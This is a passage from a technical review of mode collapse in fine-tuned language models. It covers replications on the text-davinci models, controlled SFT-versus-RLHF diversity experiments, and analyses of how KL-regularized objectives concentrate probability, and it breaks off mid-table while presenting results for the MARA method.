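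On janus's original prompt, text-davinci-002 collapsed onto 97 but text-davinci-003 did not. text-davinci-002 also collapsed on another of janus's prompts, which presented the request as a chat with an AI assistant. The researchers added two prompts in which a Python session or a command line was about to print a random number. Across these four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. On a further prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models. The researchers called this result weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer that prompt with a number in the range.

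The results on the two new prompts are not much of a challenge to janus, who had already reported that text-davinci-002's numbers were fairly evenly distributed when the prompt imitated a Python session. The researchers said, though, that their early attempts to rewrite the new prompts as questions and answers had not produced collapse either. Their result on janus's own prompts is more telling, because the supervised model collapsed and the RLHF model did not, which is the opposite of what the post's first title implied.

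The researchers also returned to the story about LaMDA's lawyer, this time using davinci and cutting the prompt before any mention of leaving. In six of ten continuations, somebody left within a few lines. Three others repeated endlessly. The early exit was therefore already a likely ending before any fine-tuning, which makes it a poor example of something fine-tuning had created. The result does not show that davinci was as narrow as text-davinci-002 under equal conditions, because the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.3, which by itself makes a model favour its most likely continuation.

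*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* offered the KL penalty, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually lacks, as an explanation for the difference between the two trained models. The researchers noted that if the KL between two distributions is small enough, their entropies must be close. They added that this bound might be too loose to matter in practice, and the cat-naming example, in which complete collapse added little KL, suggests the same. The penalty is also averaged over the training prompts, so a model could collapse on a rare kind of request with almost no increase in the penalty. A reply to the post cited a remark by Anthropic researchers that the penalty might make no difference.

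The researchers also argued that imitation of RLHF models was unlikely to have narrowed text-davinci-002, because text-davinci-003 had not collapsed. This inference is weak. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 after text-davinci-002, so the rated answers must have come from earlier models, which may have behaved differently.

The comparison rests on only five number prompts and one story. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so the researchers had to plot each entropy as a range. They first used davinci as the base model, then switched to code-davinci-002 for the number tests after readers pointed out that both trained models were derived from code-davinci-002. OpenAI was withdrawing that model from public access at about the same time. A reader who had earlier tried janus's die prompt on text-davinci-003 found that the model gave the numbers one to six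 almost no probability and gave more to an X or a blank line, so there was no meaningful distribution over the faces to compare.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had generated large amounts of poetry with these models, objected to the measure itself. In a comment on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, Gwern argued that the entropy of the next token can stay high even when every sample reaches the same outcome. A chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have several equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to victory. Similarly, the wedding-party stories might differ from one another at every step and still all end at a wedding.

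A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a model writes a 200-word story by choosing between two equally likely synonyms at each word. The entropy is one bit per word, and there are 2^200 possible stories, but they all have the same plot. A test that asks for a single random number cannot detect this kind of narrowing, because the answer has no wording that can vary separately from its content.

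Gwern ranked the models, from most to least varied, as davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. In one evening of writing Japanese waka, a form of short unrhymed verse, Gwern got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, whose attempts all resembled greeting cards. text-davinci-002 varied its topics readily and even switched to other forms. These are one user's impressions, without counts or blind comparison, and they contradict the number tests only if the two measure the same thing. RLHF quite possibly left text-davinci-003 with fairly even random numbers but a single style of poem.

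Gwern proposed measuring variety over whole texts, for example by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One of the researchers replied that they had already tried this with OpenAI's embeddings and given up, because the embeddings placed similar completions far apart. Researchers developed better measures of whole outputs only later. In the same reply, the researcher said that the post was not meant to deny that mode collapse exists, and that clearer examples had since turned up.

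### When one answer is the right behaviour

In a separate objection to janus's post, Christiano accepted that the output had narrowed but questioned whether that was a fault. He wrote that text-davinci-002 was supposed to do what the user asked as well as it could, not to sample from possible worlds. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model gives it an 80% probability. A base model might say "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in 20%. Christiano thought it better to say "Probably" every time, so that each user learns how uncertain the answer is and nobody gets a flat "No" by chance. By this standard, a good assistant's answers should have lower entropy than a base model's, because the assistant expresses uncertainty in its wording rather than by varying its answer between samples.

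He qualified the argument. Variety is useful when a user wants to choose among several drafts, or when software samples many solutions and takes a majority vote. The fine-tuned model is also worse for a user who wants a plausible continuation of some text. He doubted, too, that text-davinci-002 was competent enough to answer "Probably", and expected it to output "Yes" every time, in which case its wording would not express the uncertainty either.

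He did not defend the preference for 97 either. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot reward variation between samples. Any small, accidental difference between the scores of two numbers then affects the result. In the formula of Korbak and colleagues, if 97 and 100 other numbers start equally likely, 97 scores 0.1 higher than the rest, and β is 0.02, the probability of 97 rises from 1% to about 60%. Christiano expected that learning to randomise properly might take "orders of magnitude more labels". FeedME has no reward model, but if its raters also scored answers one at a time, they could not reward an even spread either.

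*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggested that mode collapse could be desirable for safety when language models are used to predict what humans would write. A model that spreads its probability too widely would often produce text no human would write, while a narrower model would make fewer of these errors but miss some human answers. The argument offers little support for mode collapse in tasks that need variety, such as generating story ideas.

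### Confidence before and after post-training

If a model says "Yes" every time, a developer might still recover its uncertainty from the probabilities behind the word, but only if those probabilities remain calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, compared calibration before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but the match was much less close after post-training. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

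In a late addition, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* accepted OpenAI's comparison of a model with its own base as a case of an RLHF model with lower entropy. Outsiders could not reliably make that comparison for the text-davinci models. But each exam question has one correct option, so the plots show misplaced confidence, not a loss of good alternatives. OpenAI also published no plot for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear which training stage caused the misplaced confidence.

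Newer work, such as the Mistral-7B comparison in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, suggests that preference training harms calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does. The random-number prompts had shown the reverse pattern, in which the supervised model collapsed and the RLHF model still gave varied answers. Confidence on exam questions and evenness over random numbers may have different causes, so neither result can be inferred from the other.

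The collapse that janus described was real on at least some prompts, since the Conjecture researchers found it again in text-davinci-002. But janus and many readers had assumed its cause from OpenAI's description of a different model. The text-davinci models may have differed in their data as well as their training method, and OpenAI disclosed little about either, so further prompting could not have shown what reinforcement learning contributed. To find that out, researchers needed to train models themselves, from the same base and on known data, and compare them after each stage.

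## The first controlled comparisons, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, and compared SFT alone, SFT followed by RLHF, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. They measured how well each handled familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and how varied its answers were.

### Training and testing LLaMA 7B

For summarisation, they used the data from Stiennon and colleagues, which contains about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and about 64,000 comparisons between summaries. They used PPO for reinforcement learning, with a β of 0.05. To save computing time, they trained only the last 20% of the model's layers.

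The instruction-following models came from AlpacaFarm, a research project that had also started from LLaMA 7B. AlpacaFarm had trained its SFT model to imitate answers from text-davinci-003. Human raters had then compared the SFT model's answers to provide training data for the reward model.

GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and picked the better one, which gave every model a win rate. On pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already compared, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 71.7% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another about 70% of the time.

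Kirk and colleagues tested the summarisers on unfamiliar prompts, which were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They tested the instruction-following models on two unfamiliar sets of requests. The first, AlpacaEval, collects requests from several public datasets. The second, Sequential Instructions, which they created, contains requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

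### RLHF and unfamiliar prompts

RLHF beat SFT on every test set. Best-of-16 did better still on summaries, but RLHF came first on instructions.

A model may do well on unfamiliar prompts only because it is better at everything. Kirk and colleagues therefore also calculated a generalisation gap, the win rate on familiar prompts minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones. The gap was similar for all three methods on news articles and on AlpacaEval. On the multi-step instructions, it was much smaller for RLHF than for SFT.

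RLHF looked slightly better when the models were compared head to head. Its win rate against SFT was about 3.5% higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar prompts, and the win rate of best-of-16 rose by a similar amount. From both measures, Kirk and colleagues concluded that RLHF generalises better than SFT under the largest shift, and about as well or slightly worse under milder ones.

The result on news articles depends on GPT-4's judgments being reliable. In a small check, two people judged each model's summaries of 25 articles. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference for 24% of these articles and the SFT model's for 8%. The human judges preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time, so they saw no advantage for RLHF. The check is too small to overturn the main result, but it casts doubt on the size of the improvement.

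Kirk and colleagues mentioned two possible reasons why RLHF might generalise better than SFT, but tested neither. One is that SFT trains a model only on demonstrations, while reinforcement learning also trains it on its own answers, including kinds that no demonstrator would write. The other is that SFT sometimes teaches a model answers that conflict with what it learned from its original training text, and that RLHF does this less.

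### Three ways to measure variety

To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues scored their sets of 16 summaries, sampled at temperature 1, with three metrics.

The simplest metric counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "The cat sat" and "the cat slept" contain six words in total, of which four are distinct, so the score for single words is 4/6, or 0.67. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers this score even when the writing is no duller. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposed dividing the number of distinct words by the number expected if someone drew the same total at random from the vocabulary. As *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, for C words and a vocabulary of V words that number is

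E = V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C].

With a vocabulary of ten words, E is 4.69 for a text of six words and 7.18 for a text of twelve. If the shorter text has four distinct words and the longer one has six, their plain scores are 0.67 and 0.50, but their adjusted scores are nearly equal, at 0.85 and 0.84. Kirk and colleagues averaged the adjusted score over runs of one to five words.

The adjustment barely changes the score when outputs are short and the vocabulary is large. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an output of 500 tokens, E is about 496, so the plain and adjusted scores are almost the same.

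In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) separated how a text says something (form) from what it says (content). "I feel fine" and "I feel very well" differ in form but hardly in content. Tevet and Berant observed that it is easy to vary form alone but almost impossible to vary content without changing form.

The second metric is meant to measure differences in content. A program called Sentence-BERT converts each summary into an embedding, and each pair of embeddings is compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity. If three summaries had pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average would be 0.6 and the diversity score 0.4.

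The third metric comes from *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022). A classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another (+1), entails it (−1) or does neither (0), and the metric adds up the scores. For example, "The tenant moved out in May" contradicts "The tenant never left" (+1), entails "The tenant moved out" (−1) and has no bearing on "The fridge is broken" (0).

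This metric suits conversation better than summaries, because "yes" and "no" may both be reasonable replies in a conversation. If two summaries of the same post contradict each other, at least one is probably wrong, so a high score can be a sign of errors.

### Less variety for each post, little change between posts

RLHF sharply reduced per-input diversity on the n-gram and embedding metrics. Across-input diversity also fell on both, but only slightly. Neither kind of diversity differed meaningfully on the contradiction metric.

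Kirk and colleagues called the small fall in diversity across inputs the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF itself causes this type of collapse, but their evidence is mixed. They repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, another family of base models from Meta, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the largest, which is close in size to LLaMA 7B. Best-of-N sampling used 64 samples in this experiment.

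| Metric | Per-input: SFT | Per-input: RLHF | Across-input: SFT | Across-input: RLHF | Across-input: best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Contradiction score | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The RLHF model's per-input n-gram score was 0.07. Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, so the model wrote almost the same summary every time. The contradiction score also fell steeply, which is consistent with summaries that restate one another. Across posts, however, the RLHF model's summaries were exactly as varied as the SFT model's on all three metrics.

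Smaller OPT models lost some variety across posts. At 125 million parameters, RLHF lowered the embedding score from 0.73 to 0.63 and the n-gram score from 0.86 to 0.69. These differences mostly shrank as the models grew, but the loss of variety among outputs for the same input was severe at every size. Kirk and colleagues tried only one learning rate for some of the larger OPT models, so careful tuning might have produced a less extreme collapse.

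The diversity results come from summarisation alone. In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that the metrics, designed for short outputs, were unreliable for the longer answers that RLHF models tend to write. Another possible explanation is that the AlpacaFarm SFT model already lacked diversity before AlpacaFarm applied RLHF, because it was trained to imitate text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. In that case, the comparison would understate how much diversity RLHF removes.

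For summarisation, too, the baseline was the SFT model. The experiment therefore measures how much variety reinforcement learning removed after SFT, but not how much SFT had already removed from the base model.

Some of the lost variety may have been worthless. At temperature 1, the SFT model still samples from the tail of improbable tokens that Holtzman and colleagues blamed for incoherent text, and incoherent summaries count towards diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes that even a random set of sentences can look diverse, so a diversity score means little without a measure of quality. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity and quality separately, so their results do not show how many good and distinct summaries each model could write for a post.

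### What best-of-16 rules out

RLHF might narrow a model's output because the reward model gives high scores to only a narrow range of answers. If it scored one style highest for every post, any method that selected answers by those scores would favour that style. Best-of-16 tests this explanation because it uses the same reward model without reinforcement learning.

With LLaMA, best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied across posts as the SFT model's on the n-gram and embedding metrics. Kirk and colleagues concluded that using a reward model could not by itself explain the fall in across-input diversity under RLHF, so something about reinforcement learning must have contributed.

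This conclusion holds only for fairly gentle selection. Choosing the best of N samples moves the output distribution by a KL of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. PPO can produce a much larger KL, and Kirk and colleagues did not compare the two methods at equal KL. A reward model that does little harm at a KL of 1.8 might do more at a larger one. In the OPT experiment, best-of-64 had slightly lower across-input scores than RLHF at the largest model size, so the clear separation seen with LLaMA did not recur there.

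Best-of-16 also doesn't explain the larger effect, the narrowing of answers to a single prompt, because Kirk and colleagues reported only its across-input diversity. Selection alone can cause such narrowing. If a model generates the cat name Misty 20% of the time and the reward model scores that name highest, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is Misty is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%. Best-of-16 would then return Misty about 97% of the time without any reinforcement learning. The effect on summaries would be weaker, because they have far more possible wordings than cat names, but these results don't show how large it would be.

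### A stronger penalty made things worse

Kirk and colleagues trained further LLaMA summarisers with different values of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Larger values generally lowered quality, and they also lowered per-input diversity. The penalty was supposed to protect variety, and Kirk and colleagues had expected that a larger β might trade some quality for diversity. In red-teaming experiments by Perez and colleagues, a stronger penalty had gone with more varied questions.

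Increasing β alone did not restore the lost variety in this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the formula of Korbak and colleagues. As β grows, the optimum approaches the reference model, here the more varied SFT model, so a sufficiently strong penalty should have brought variety back. Kirk and colleagues gave no explanation. The most likely one is that PPO did not reach the optimum, as apparently happened when Khalifa and colleagues' model kept producing one thank-you sentence.

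### Variety in tokens and in whole answers

Kirk and colleagues measured finished summaries, while the Conjecture researchers had measured the entropy of a single next token. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, studied both. They trained a series of models in a controlled set-up, measured diversity after each step, and compared the results with some open-weight models. SFT and reward-based training affected token-level and whole-output diversity differently.

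The story built from free choices between synonyms had high token-level diversity but only one plot. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a model chooses among eight equally likely opening words and then continues each in only one way. Over a 200-word story, its entropy averages 0.015 bits per word, yet it can produce eight entirely different stories. This model would look almost completely collapsed on a token-level measure, but a user who wants a fresh idea would prefer it to one that only swaps synonyms.

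Researchers can therefore blame different training stages without disagreeing about the facts. If one group reports next-token entropy and another compares whole answers, each may correctly identify the stage that most changed what it measured.

### From public opinion to text-davinci-003

Comparing a trained model with its predecessor shows what training removed, but not how much variety there should be. Some researchers therefore compared models with people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the options with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

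On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%. People's answers vary far more, even within one political party. To find out which groups' views the model's answers resembled, Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's answers so that the most common opinion dominated. The model's answers were close to the exaggerated answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

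This is the reverse of the random-number tests, in which text-davinci-002 collapsed and text-davinci-003 did not. On a scale where 1 means the model's answers perfectly match the spread of opinion in a group, the original davinci scored 0.792 for political moderates, text-davinci-002 scored 0.763 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. Evidently a model can spread its answers fairly evenly on one kind of question and still give nearly the same answer every time on another.

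Santurkar and colleagues also found that the base models' answers best matched the opinions of moderates and people on lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's instruction-following models were closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. AI21's model trained on human feedback stayed close to the base models. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's opinions.

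The survey format may exaggerate the narrowing. Santurkar and colleagues counted only the probabilities of the listed options and rescaled them to sum to one, so a model could not answer by explaining that people disagree. That explanation might be the best answer by Christiano's standard. Santurkar and colleagues also warned against making a match with public opinion the goal, since it would reproduce people's prejudices too.

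*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) reported a similar result for fiction. Hamilton collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different kinds of author, which he attributed to overfitting during alignment training. But both studies compared finished commercial models, and it was uncertain how those models had been trained, the same problem that had misled janus.

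### Simulated populations

Open models allowed a closer comparison. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked whether a language model can stand in for a group of people whose ideas differ. Variation in a group's answers counts as what they called conceptual diversity when it comes from people firmly holding different views, not from everyone wavering between the same two answers.

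To simulate many people with one model, the researchers put a different text before each question. Some texts were personas that gave a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Others were unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, either intact or with the words scrambled. The researchers also tried the question on its own, at the model's default temperature and at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.

In one task, simulated people named the colour they associated with each of 199 words. Each person answered twice, so the researchers could compare the difference between one person's answers with the differences between people. In the other task, they answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half of these questions were about animals and half about US politicians. The researchers then used a clustering method to estimate the probability that the group held more than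 one concept of each animal or politician.

The researchers compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Most of the preference training used AI feedback, in which another model supplies the comparisons instead of a person.

| Without the preference training | With it | Feedback and method | Tasks with enough valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | Starling | AI, reinforcement learning | Both |
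| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | AI, DPO | Both |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | AI, DPO | Both |
| Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat | Human, PPO | Neither |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO | AI, DPO | Similarity only |

No model matched human diversity on the colour task, and only a few models without preference training did so on the similarity task. The preference-trained models were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that training, though the Gemma pair was a partial exception. In the similarity task, preference training lowered the estimated probability of more than one concept by about 8 percentage points. For people, that probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians, but the models mostly showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

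In the colour task, preference training lowered the diversity score by about 0.5. People scored 15.82 and all the models scored far lower, so most of the gap between models and people existed without this training. For abstract words, the models tended to give stock associations, such as gold for fame and green for jealousy. But for the word "skin", some gave a wider range of tones than the human participants, who mostly chose light ones.

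Randomness alone can produce a high colour score, even when the simulated people don't differ in their ideas. For each person, the score is the absolute difference between two distances, divided by √2. One distance is between that person's own two answers, and the other is the average distance between answers from different people. Suppose everyone tosses a coin for each answer and says red or blue, two colours that are 100 units apart. Each person's own answers differ by either 0 or 100, while answers from different people differ by 50 on average. The score is 50/√2, or about 35, more than twice the human figure, although all these people are alike. This effect of randomness may help explain why unrelated and scrambled sentences raised diversity more than personas did.

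The choice of models also limits what the results show about RLHF. Murthy and colleagues had only one pair trained on human preferences, and its Llama base model gave too many invalid answers to be useful in either task, so the usable evidence concerns AI feedback. Zephyr-Mistral and Mistral-Instruct were trained separately from one base model, as were the two Gemma models, so differences in their supervised data could account for part of the gap. OpenChat, which the study used as an unaligned model, had already been trained with a form of reinforcement learning.

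*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that when four models were fine-tuned on answers from the people they were supposed to represent, more data brought the models' diversity closer to that of those people in every case. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model, and that the choice of training answers matters a great deal.

### From 7 billion parameters to current models

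Kirk and colleagues' experiment is still the best early evidence that reinforcement learning on a learned reward can itself reduce the variety of a model's outputs. The SFT and RLHF summarisers shared a base model, a dataset and a set of test posts, and the RLHF model started as a copy of the SFT one. A difference in variety between them therefore has few other possible causes, and the models' small size does not make it less real.

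The size of the diversity loss may differ in current assistants, which are far larger, go through more training stages and answer many kinds of request, whereas these models only wrote short summaries of Reddit posts. Repetition also does little harm in summarisation, since a reader usually needs only one summary. Kirk and colleagues suggested SFT for story generation and red-teaming, where variety matters more, but they had not measured diversity on either task.

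Trends across the tested model sizes do not show how larger models would behave. In the OPT experiment, the loss of across-input diversity disappeared by 6.7 billion parameters, but the loss of per-input diversity stayed severe, so extrapolating the two trends would give opposite forecasts. Murthy and colleagues left open whether larger models would behave like the 7-billion-parameter ones they tested.

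Training methods have also changed. Kirk and colleagues tested PPO with one reward model per task, before DPO and verifiable rewards became common. *Mind the Gap* (2025) later compared the training stages of two OLMo models, again with 7 billion parameters, and found that DPO reduced diversity more than SFT did, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little further effect. If that pattern holds more widely, the 2023 result reflects training on preferences more than reinforcement learning in general.

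## How the training objective concentrates probability, 2023 to 2026

Korbak and colleagues had shown that with a KL penalty, the optimal model does not collapse completely, but not how much variety it keeps. Several groups later worked this out and concluded that, at settings developers often use, a perfectly trained model with perfect rewards would still give nearly the same answer every time. If they are right, better optimisation will not prevent collapse, even when the objective includes the penalty.

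### From a small majority to near-unanimity

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for training that almost entirely erases a minority preference. In the paper's example, 51% of raters prefer the first of two answers. A reward model that reflects this split exactly gives the first answer a slightly higher reward, so a language model that maximises reward without a penalty never gives the second.

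With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on β. A 51% preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(51/49), or about 0.04. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the optimum is as follows.

| β | Share of the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the optimum reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer coffee to tea, while the reference model suggests tea 99% of the time. The optimum at β = 1 still suggests tea about 98.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues stressed that this bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Stopping training early reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because the optimum is biased.

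Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly reference models distribute probability by sampling pairs of answers from models built on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One answer in a pair was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspected that length was responsible, since longer texts are less probable. A long answer has many near-identical variants, each improbable, so the ratio between the probabilities of two particular texts is a poor measure of how much a model favours one opinion over another.

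Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences. The bonus also encourages nonsense, because there are so many nonsensical texts to spread probability over. Perplexity, which rises as a model's tokens become less predictable, reached about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 7 under the ordinary penalty. They therefore kept the KL penalty for texts that are improbable under the reference model and used the entropy bonus only for the rest. The mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's, measured as KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

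Matching the raters' split is a reasonable aim on questions of taste, but a model that did so on a factual question would give a wrong answer as often as raters mistakenly prefer it.

### The ratio between two answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, made the argument more general. They started from the known optimum, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant. The constant cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. For two answers A and B, with π* for the optimum, ρ for the reference model and r for the reward,

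log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(ρ(A)/ρ(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

A developer can therefore predict how the two answers will compare after perfect training without having to train a model. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and used the formula to find when this happens.

If the reference model gives A and B equally often, only the rewards matter, and their effect is exponential. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times more likely. At the larger β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference among raters, would make the better answer about 485 million times more likely. Training amplifies any small but consistent bias in the rewards in the same way, including raters' preference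 for familiar text.

If A and B have equal rewards, the second term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This case matters for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually scores 1. If the reference model produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Lowering β shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones but leaves this 15-to-1 ratio unchanged.

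In this second case, the objective neither corrects nor adds to the reference model's existing imbalance, so "designed to mode collapse" is too strong a description.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two terms can cancel. GX-Chen and colleagues built a toy problem with 100 possible answers, two of which were good. The commoner one had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05. The rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of about −5.95, so the reference model gave it roughly a seventh as often. The two are equally likely at the optimum when

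β = (1 − 0.75)/(−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.132.

The formula gives these ratios at other settings:

| β | More likely answer | Times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Commoner | 4.1 |
| 0.15 | Commoner | 1.3 |
| 0.132 | Neither | 1 |
| 0.1 | Rarer, better | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | Rarer, better | about 10 billion |

In their simulation, the favoured answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1, as predicted. β therefore determines whether a common, fairly good answer or a rare, better one gets most of the probability, rather than simply trading quality against variety. Both answers get substantial probability only within a narrow range of β. Each pair of answers has its own balancing value, so a single β generally cannot balance three or more answers.

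### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty, called the reverse KL, averages log(π/ρ) over answers sampled from the model in training, π. The forward KL averages log(ρ/π) over answers sampled from the reference model, ρ. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering, which suggests that switching to the forward KL might reduce mode collapse.

*ARMOR* (2026) explains that the reverse KL penalizes a model for producing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not directly for dropping good text that the reference model would have produced. A model can therefore narrow its output to a few answers with little penalty if the reference model already favoured them. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) also blamed the reverse KL for the loss of diversity in models trained to reason.

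GX-Chen and colleagues replied that the textbook account assumes a model too simple to fit its target. A single bell curve cannot match a distribution with two peaks, so it settles on one peak under the reverse KL and spreads across both under the forward KL. A sufficiently flexible model can match both peaks under either KL, so whether it learns two peaks depends on whether the target has them.

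A forward penalty does change the target. The optimum becomes

π(y) = β ρ(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The table applies both formulas to the cat names from the earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.

| β | Penalty | Ash | Smoke | Misty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
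| 0.2 | Reverse | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | Forward | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | Reverse | 1.00 | 10^−9 | 10^−44 |
| 0.01 | Forward | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

The forward penalty leaves far more probability on the losing names at low β, but Ash still gets 98%. It also keeps the reference model's probability ratio between equally rewarded answers, exactly as the reverse penalty does. GX-Chen and colleagues also proved that training with a forward penalty is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL towards any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition does not automatically apply. Xiao and colleagues had already shown that replacing the KL with other divergences from the same broad family leaves the reference model's bias in place. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies collapse onto a few problem-solving strategies, also argues that both forward and reverse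 KL fail.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained towards a fixed target instead of adding a forward penalty to the reward. The target was the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions of its right answers preserved. They trained with divergences ranging from mode-seeking to mass-covering. On a benchmark of theorem proving in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, their method covered more problems than any earlier method they compared. The direction of the divergence can therefore matter when a model cannot match its target exactly, but reversing only the penalty is a much weaker change.

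### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues proposed to choose a more varied target by adjusting the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a few steps to an ordinary training update:

1. Sample a batch of answers, score them, and set a threshold τ for a good answer. With a learned reward model, τ can be an upper percentile of the batch's scores.
2. Among the answers that reach τ, pick the one with the highest reference probability. This is the anchor, z.
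3. Replace the reward of every answer y that reaches τ with r(z) + β(log ρ(z) − log ρ(y)).
4. Leave the rewards of the other answers unchanged.
5. Update the model as usual, using the new rewards.

The third step gives each good answer a reward bonus exactly large enough to cancel its rarity under the reference model. When the new reward is put into the formula for the optimum, every good answer gets the same weight, ρ(z) exp(r(z)/β).

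In the cat-name example, with β = 0.2 and τ = 0.7, the anchor is Ash. Smoke's reward rises from 0.8 to 1 + 0.2 × log(0.5/0.3), or about 1.10. At the new optimum, Ash and Smoke each have a probability just under 50%, and Misty has about 0.1%. MARA treats everything above the threshold as equally good, so the raters' slight preference for Ash over Smoke disappears.

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to output either 1 or 2 at random in a set format. Both numbers earned the full reward. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run of ordinary training ended up giving a single number. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

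The second experiment was closer to ordinary RLHF. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on real chat requests with a learned reward model, then tested on creative prompts with a different reward model. The comparison methods were group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt, and a similar algorithm called RLOO. Higher numbers are better in every column, and the last column gives the average number of functionally distinct answers.

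| Model | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
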